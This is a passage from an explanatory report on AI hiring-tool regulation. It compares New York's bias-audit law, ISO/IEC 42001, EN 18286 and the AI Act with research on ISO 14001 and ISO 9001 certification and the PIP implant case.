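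An employer that avoids the law by starting to give interviews as much weight as a score may be making more careful decisions, and Wright and colleagues note that the law may encourage this. But the interviewers could be more biased than the software. The law doesn't require employers to measure bias in human decisions, so an applicant who finds an impact ratio of 0.7 can't tell whether asking for a human reviewer would help.

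The law did create a market for audits, with at least 11 firms working in it by late 2024, and it made some employers measure their tools' effects for the first time. It also made figures public that outsiders could check, which is how researchers discovered the random scores, the faulty ratios and the missing applicants. It is unknown whether the law has reduced discrimination, because the published audits are an unrepresentative sample and often can't be compared from year to year.

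A pass mark would give the ratios more force, and Wright and colleagues suggest one even though any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. On its own, it would also give employers another reason to hide bad results or claim an exemption. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered a safe harbour, a rule that would protect employers from liability for what they disclose under a local law. Such a rule would make honest publication less risky, but if it were too broad, it could deprive rejected applicants of their best evidence.

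## Certified management systems and their effect on results

A management-system certificate covers only a vendor's procedures and records, while a bias audit under New York's law at least produces figures about applicants. The theory behind certification is that a company that plans and checks its work and corrects its mistakes will make better products. Researchers have been able to test whether results improve, because companies have held similar certificates for quality and environmental management since the last century.

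### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Under ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of ISO/IEC 42001, senior managers must adopt an AI policy, provide the necessary resources and make someone responsible for reporting to them on how the system performs. The company decides which of its activities the system covers. It must then follow a procedure for managing risk:

1. It sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
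2. It assesses how likely each risk is and what the consequences could be for the company, for individuals and for society.
3. It chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk, and compares them with a reference list in an annex.
4. It writes down which controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others.
5. Management approves the plan and accepts the risks that remain.

The company must also assess how its AI systems could affect people, including through foreseeable misuse. It has to keep records, run internal audits and correct any failure to meet the standard.

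ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess harm to individuals and society as well as to itself, so one expert on the European committee was only partly right to complain that it treats risk as risk to the organisation. The larger gap is that the company decides how much harm is acceptable. Suppose one vendor of CV-screening software decides that an impact ratio below 0.9 is unacceptable, and another sets the limit at 0.6. Both could earn the same certificate if they write down their criterion, apply it to every release and get management's approval. The vendor with the lower limit might have trouble if its customers' legal duties require more, because its policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. But ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure of its own that an auditor could hold the vendor to.

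### What EN 18286 adds

EN 18286, which supports the AI Act's article on quality management, is more closely tied to the law. In the October 2025 draft, which iTeh Standards reproduces in part, "quality" means compliance with the legal requirements. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, defines quality more broadly to include what customers expect. In the EN 18286 draft, risk means the probability and severity of harm, including interference with fundamental rights. To judge severity, a provider has to consider how many people are affected, whether the harm can be undone and whether children are at risk.

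The draft still leaves performance largely to the provider, which sets its own measurable objectives. For example, the provider can show that its system is accurate enough by using a harmonised standard (once the Commission has cited one), another published standard or its own technical solution.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (October 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Responsible use of AI in pursuit of the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
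| Who sets the targets | The organisation | The provider, within the legal requirements |
| Minimum accuracy or fairness | None | None of its own |
| How the company checks itself | Internal audits and management reviews | Reviews of the system and monitoring of products after sale |
| Effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity for quality management, now that the final version has been cited |

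In March 2026 CEN adopted ISO/IEC's text unchanged as a European standard, so a company can now advertise a certificate for "EN ISO/IEC 42001". The letters EN show only that the European standards bodies have adopted the text, but a buyer may reasonably take them as a sign that the certificate counts under the AI Act.

The presumption also doesn't depend on having a certificate. A vendor of hiring software can claim it by applying EN 18286 and checking its own work, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't provide it, even though certification requires an outside audit. A buyer who wants both legal coverage and an independent review of the vendor's procedures should ask for each separately.

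### How certification works

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sets up its management system, audits it internally and hires a certification body. The outside auditors read the documents, interview staff and look at a sample of records. If they find that the company doesn't meet a requirement, it has to fix the problem. According to the online summary *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, certificates run on a three-year cycle with an annual check, and the standard's annex contains 38 controls.

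Auditors rely on samples, so they can miss failures that a full review would find. Suppose a vendor's policy requires a bias test before every release, and staff skipped it for four of last year's 40 releases. An auditor who picks five releases at random has a 57% chance of missing all four.

The company usually chooses and pays its certifier, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Leniency is also hard to prove when the auditor is judging whether a procedure is adequate.

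### Two ways for a procedure to fail

Certificates can hide a gap between an organisation's formal procedures and its everyday work. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them, then carry on working much as before. A vendor that skips its own bias tests is an example. Boiral (2007) found something similar in nine organisations certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Managers' descriptions of the system often differed from how people behaved, and each organisation had adapted the standard to its own aims and constraints.

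In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described organisations that carry out their procedures, but with little effect on their goals. Suppose the vendor tests every release on the same old set of accountants' applications, files a report and holds a meeting about it. An auditor would find complete records, but the vendor would learn little about how the tool treats nurses, and applicants would be no better off. Bromley and Powell thought this failure was becoming more common as outsiders monitored organisations more closely.

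More frequent or surprise audits can expose a company that ignores its procedures. They help much less when everyone follows a useless procedure, and could make matters worse if staff spend more time on records and less on improving the tool. To detect a useless procedure, someone has to measure results, as the research on older certificates tried to do.

### Pollution at certified plants

Simply comparing certified plants with uncertified ones can mislead. A well-run plant may find it easy to get a certificate and would have polluted less anyway, which would make certification look more effective than it is. A plant in trouble with regulators may also want a certificate, to repair its reputation, and that would make certification look less effective than it is.

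Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tried to correct for both. They studied 3,709 US facilities, 151 of which were certified to ISO 14001 by December 2001, and measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 when each facility was breaking clean-air rules. They first modelled which facilities became certified, using their earlier violations, inspections, size and other characteristics. They then estimated the effect of certification, adjusting for unmeasured reasons why a facility might both seek certification and break the rules.

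By the paper's estimate, certification reduced the time facilities spent in violation by about 25 days a year, though anything from about 4 to 52 days would fit the data. Most of that effect comes from a statistical adjustment, which is based on the inference that the facilities that joined were otherwise more likely to break the rules. Before the adjustment, certified facilities were in violation 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of only four days a year. Even that gap is uncertain, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for all facilities, which doesn't fit with those two figures.

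That inference depends partly on Potoski and Prakash's assumption that a facility's emissions in 1995 and 1996 affected its later compliance only by making it more or less likely to seek a certificate. Their reason was that clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not emission quantities. But a plant with higher emissions may have more equipment to maintain and more rules to comply with. The result held without the assumption, though it then relied more heavily on the unmeasured factors following a bell curve.

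Compliance with the rules is also a different outcome from pollution. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined emissions at more than 3,000 US facilities and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than others did. They controlled for each facility's past emissions and violations, and again for its decision to join. Together the two studies are decent evidence that ISO 14001 did some good in the United States, even though a facility could keep its certificate without showing any improvement. Potoski and Prakash suspected, without direct evidence, that outside audits discouraged deliberate evasion and that the required procedures helped managers who hadn't understood the rules.

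Results from other countries suggest that the benefit is small and depends on how visible the problem is. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, followed 138 countries from 1991 to 2005 and found that a 1% increase in ISO 14001 certificates was associated with about 0.064% less sulphur dioxide. If that relationship held for large changes, doubling the number of certificates would be associated with a fall of about 4%. They found no significant link with water pollution in the 72 countries for which they had data. They had expected a weaker effect there because water pollution is less visible, so companies gain less credit for reducing it. Unfairness in a hiring tool is even harder for outsiders to see.

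The effect on air pollution may also depend on the law. In a similar analysis, *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found the effect only in countries with less stringent environmental rules. This is hard to reconcile with the benefits Potoski and Prakash had found at American plants, unless the United States counts as having lax rules or modest improvements at individual plants don't show up in national totals. National figures are weak evidence anyway, because a country can gain certificates and cleaner power stations at the same time for unrelated reasons.

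### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers have found less benefit from certification. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, listed 18 earlier studies, of which 12 found an improvement and six did not. This count gives weak and strong results the same weight, and the studies measured outcomes as different as recycling and dust from cement works. An earlier review of 23 studies also concluded that results varied from case to case.

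Nemati and colleagues examined whether the effect depended on how much a plant pollutes, using data for 678 American factories that made vehicles and other transport equipment. To deal with self-selection, they used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a factory seeks a certificate but have no other connection with its pollution. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, an earlier version of the paper, Nemati, Zheng and Hu reported that certification was associated with lower on-site toxic releases only among the 10% of factories that released the most. It did not reduce the toxic waste that factories sent elsewhere. All the data came from 2013, so the study couldn't compare the same factory before and after certification.

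They also explain how a certificate could increase pollution. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 vehicles a year and releases 10 kg of toxic waste for each. Certification helps it cut this to 9.5 kg, but the certificate also attracts customers, and sales rise by 10%. Total waste goes up from 10,000 kg to 10,450 kg. Similarly, a certificate might make a CV-screening tool slightly fairer but persuade many more employers to use it, so that more people would miss out on jobs because of its remaining bias.

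Another reason for the disagreement is that certified sites differ in how seriously they take the standard. Research on ISO 14001 that measured the quality of implementation found no significant overall difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified sites. Sites that implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones, but sites that implemented it poorly did not. Self-selection could explain this, because managers who take a standard seriously may run a clean plant with or without it. Either way, a buyer can't use the certificate to tell careful sites from careless ones, since both hold it.

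### Workers at companies with ISO 9001

ISO 9001 is about the quality of a company's products and services, so any effect on employees is incidental. Critics had worried that documented routines would make jobs duller and more dangerous. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't.

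Companies that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the surviving companies, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at those that were certified. The safety results were less impressive, with no clear fall in the total cost of injuries.

Matching removes differences that researchers can observe, such as industry and size, but not differences in managers' plans. A company that has just won a large customer may get certified because that customer demands it, then grow because of the order. Levine and Toffel's comparison of growth rates could also understate the benefit of certification. More of the weakest uncertified companies had closed, so the certified survivors were compared with a stronger group.

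ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, so there has been little time for research that follows certified companies for years. The older evidence suggests that buyers should expect a modest average improvement at most, with large differences between companies. But a plant's emissions are easier to measure than a hiring tool's fairness, and the ISO 14001 studies could use public records of releases and violations. Hiring decisions have no comparable register, so this research would be hard to repeat for AI even after a decade of certification.

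### The French implant maker with a certified quality system

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of breast implants. EU law on medical devices required an outside body to approve its quality system, and PIP used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. In 2010, after reports of ruptured implants increased, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received its implants.

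TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It had not examined the company's business records or had any implants tested. Either step might have exposed the fraud. A factory that sells 100,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each needs 30 tonnes of gel, so invoices for only five tonnes of the approved kind would be hard to explain. PIP's documents described a product it wasn't making, which is an extreme case of what Meyer and Rowan had written about.

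Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for compensation. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the certifier should have done. In February 2017, in *Schmitt* (case C-219/15), the Court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their duties. The Court also held that the certifiers' role was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined whether a patient could claim damages from a negligent certifier. That June, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim.

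Under the ruling, certifiers had to act on warning signs but weren't generally obliged to carry out the checks most likely to reveal them. EU legislators closed much of this gap in the 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples.

### What the AI Act keeps and changes

The AI Act follows the same model of product law. It requires a quality system, technical documentation and, for some products, an outside assessor that the provider chooses. Most listed uses, including hiring, need no outside assessor. The exceptions include some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces.

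| | Medical devices in PIP's time | Hiring software under the AI Act | Biometric systems that need an outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the quality system | A certifier chosen by the maker | The provider | An assessor chosen by the provider |
| Who tests the product | The maker, with no general duty on the certifier | The provider | The provider, and the assessor if those tests aren't satisfactory |
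| Surprise visits by a certifier | Possible but not generally required | None | Not expressly required |

For biometric systems, the Act improves on the rules that applied to PIP by letting the assessor run its own tests. For hiring software it is weaker than those rules, because no certifier would check whether a vendor had lied about its bias tests. A public authority could still investigate, but it would first need a reason to pick that vendor.

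Monitoring after sale could provide such a reason. The Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime and to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. The draft of EN 18286 has a clause for each duty. The Act's definition of serious incidents, which iTeh Standards' copy of the draft repeats, includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could count. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires monitoring, but a company that falls short of that standard risks losing its certificate rather than being fined under the AI Act.

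Monitoring after sale addresses both failures better than a certificate can, because it examines the system's results. It helped in PIP's case, where surgeons could see that implants had ruptured and report it. But if a vendor of hiring software waits for rejected applicants to complain, it may hear from almost none and conclude that nothing is wrong. Employers hold most of the information that would reveal a problem, such as how many men and women each employer's tool advances. A vendor could require employers by contract to send it those figures every quarter, and an auditor could check whether the vendor had received them and what it did when a ratio was low.
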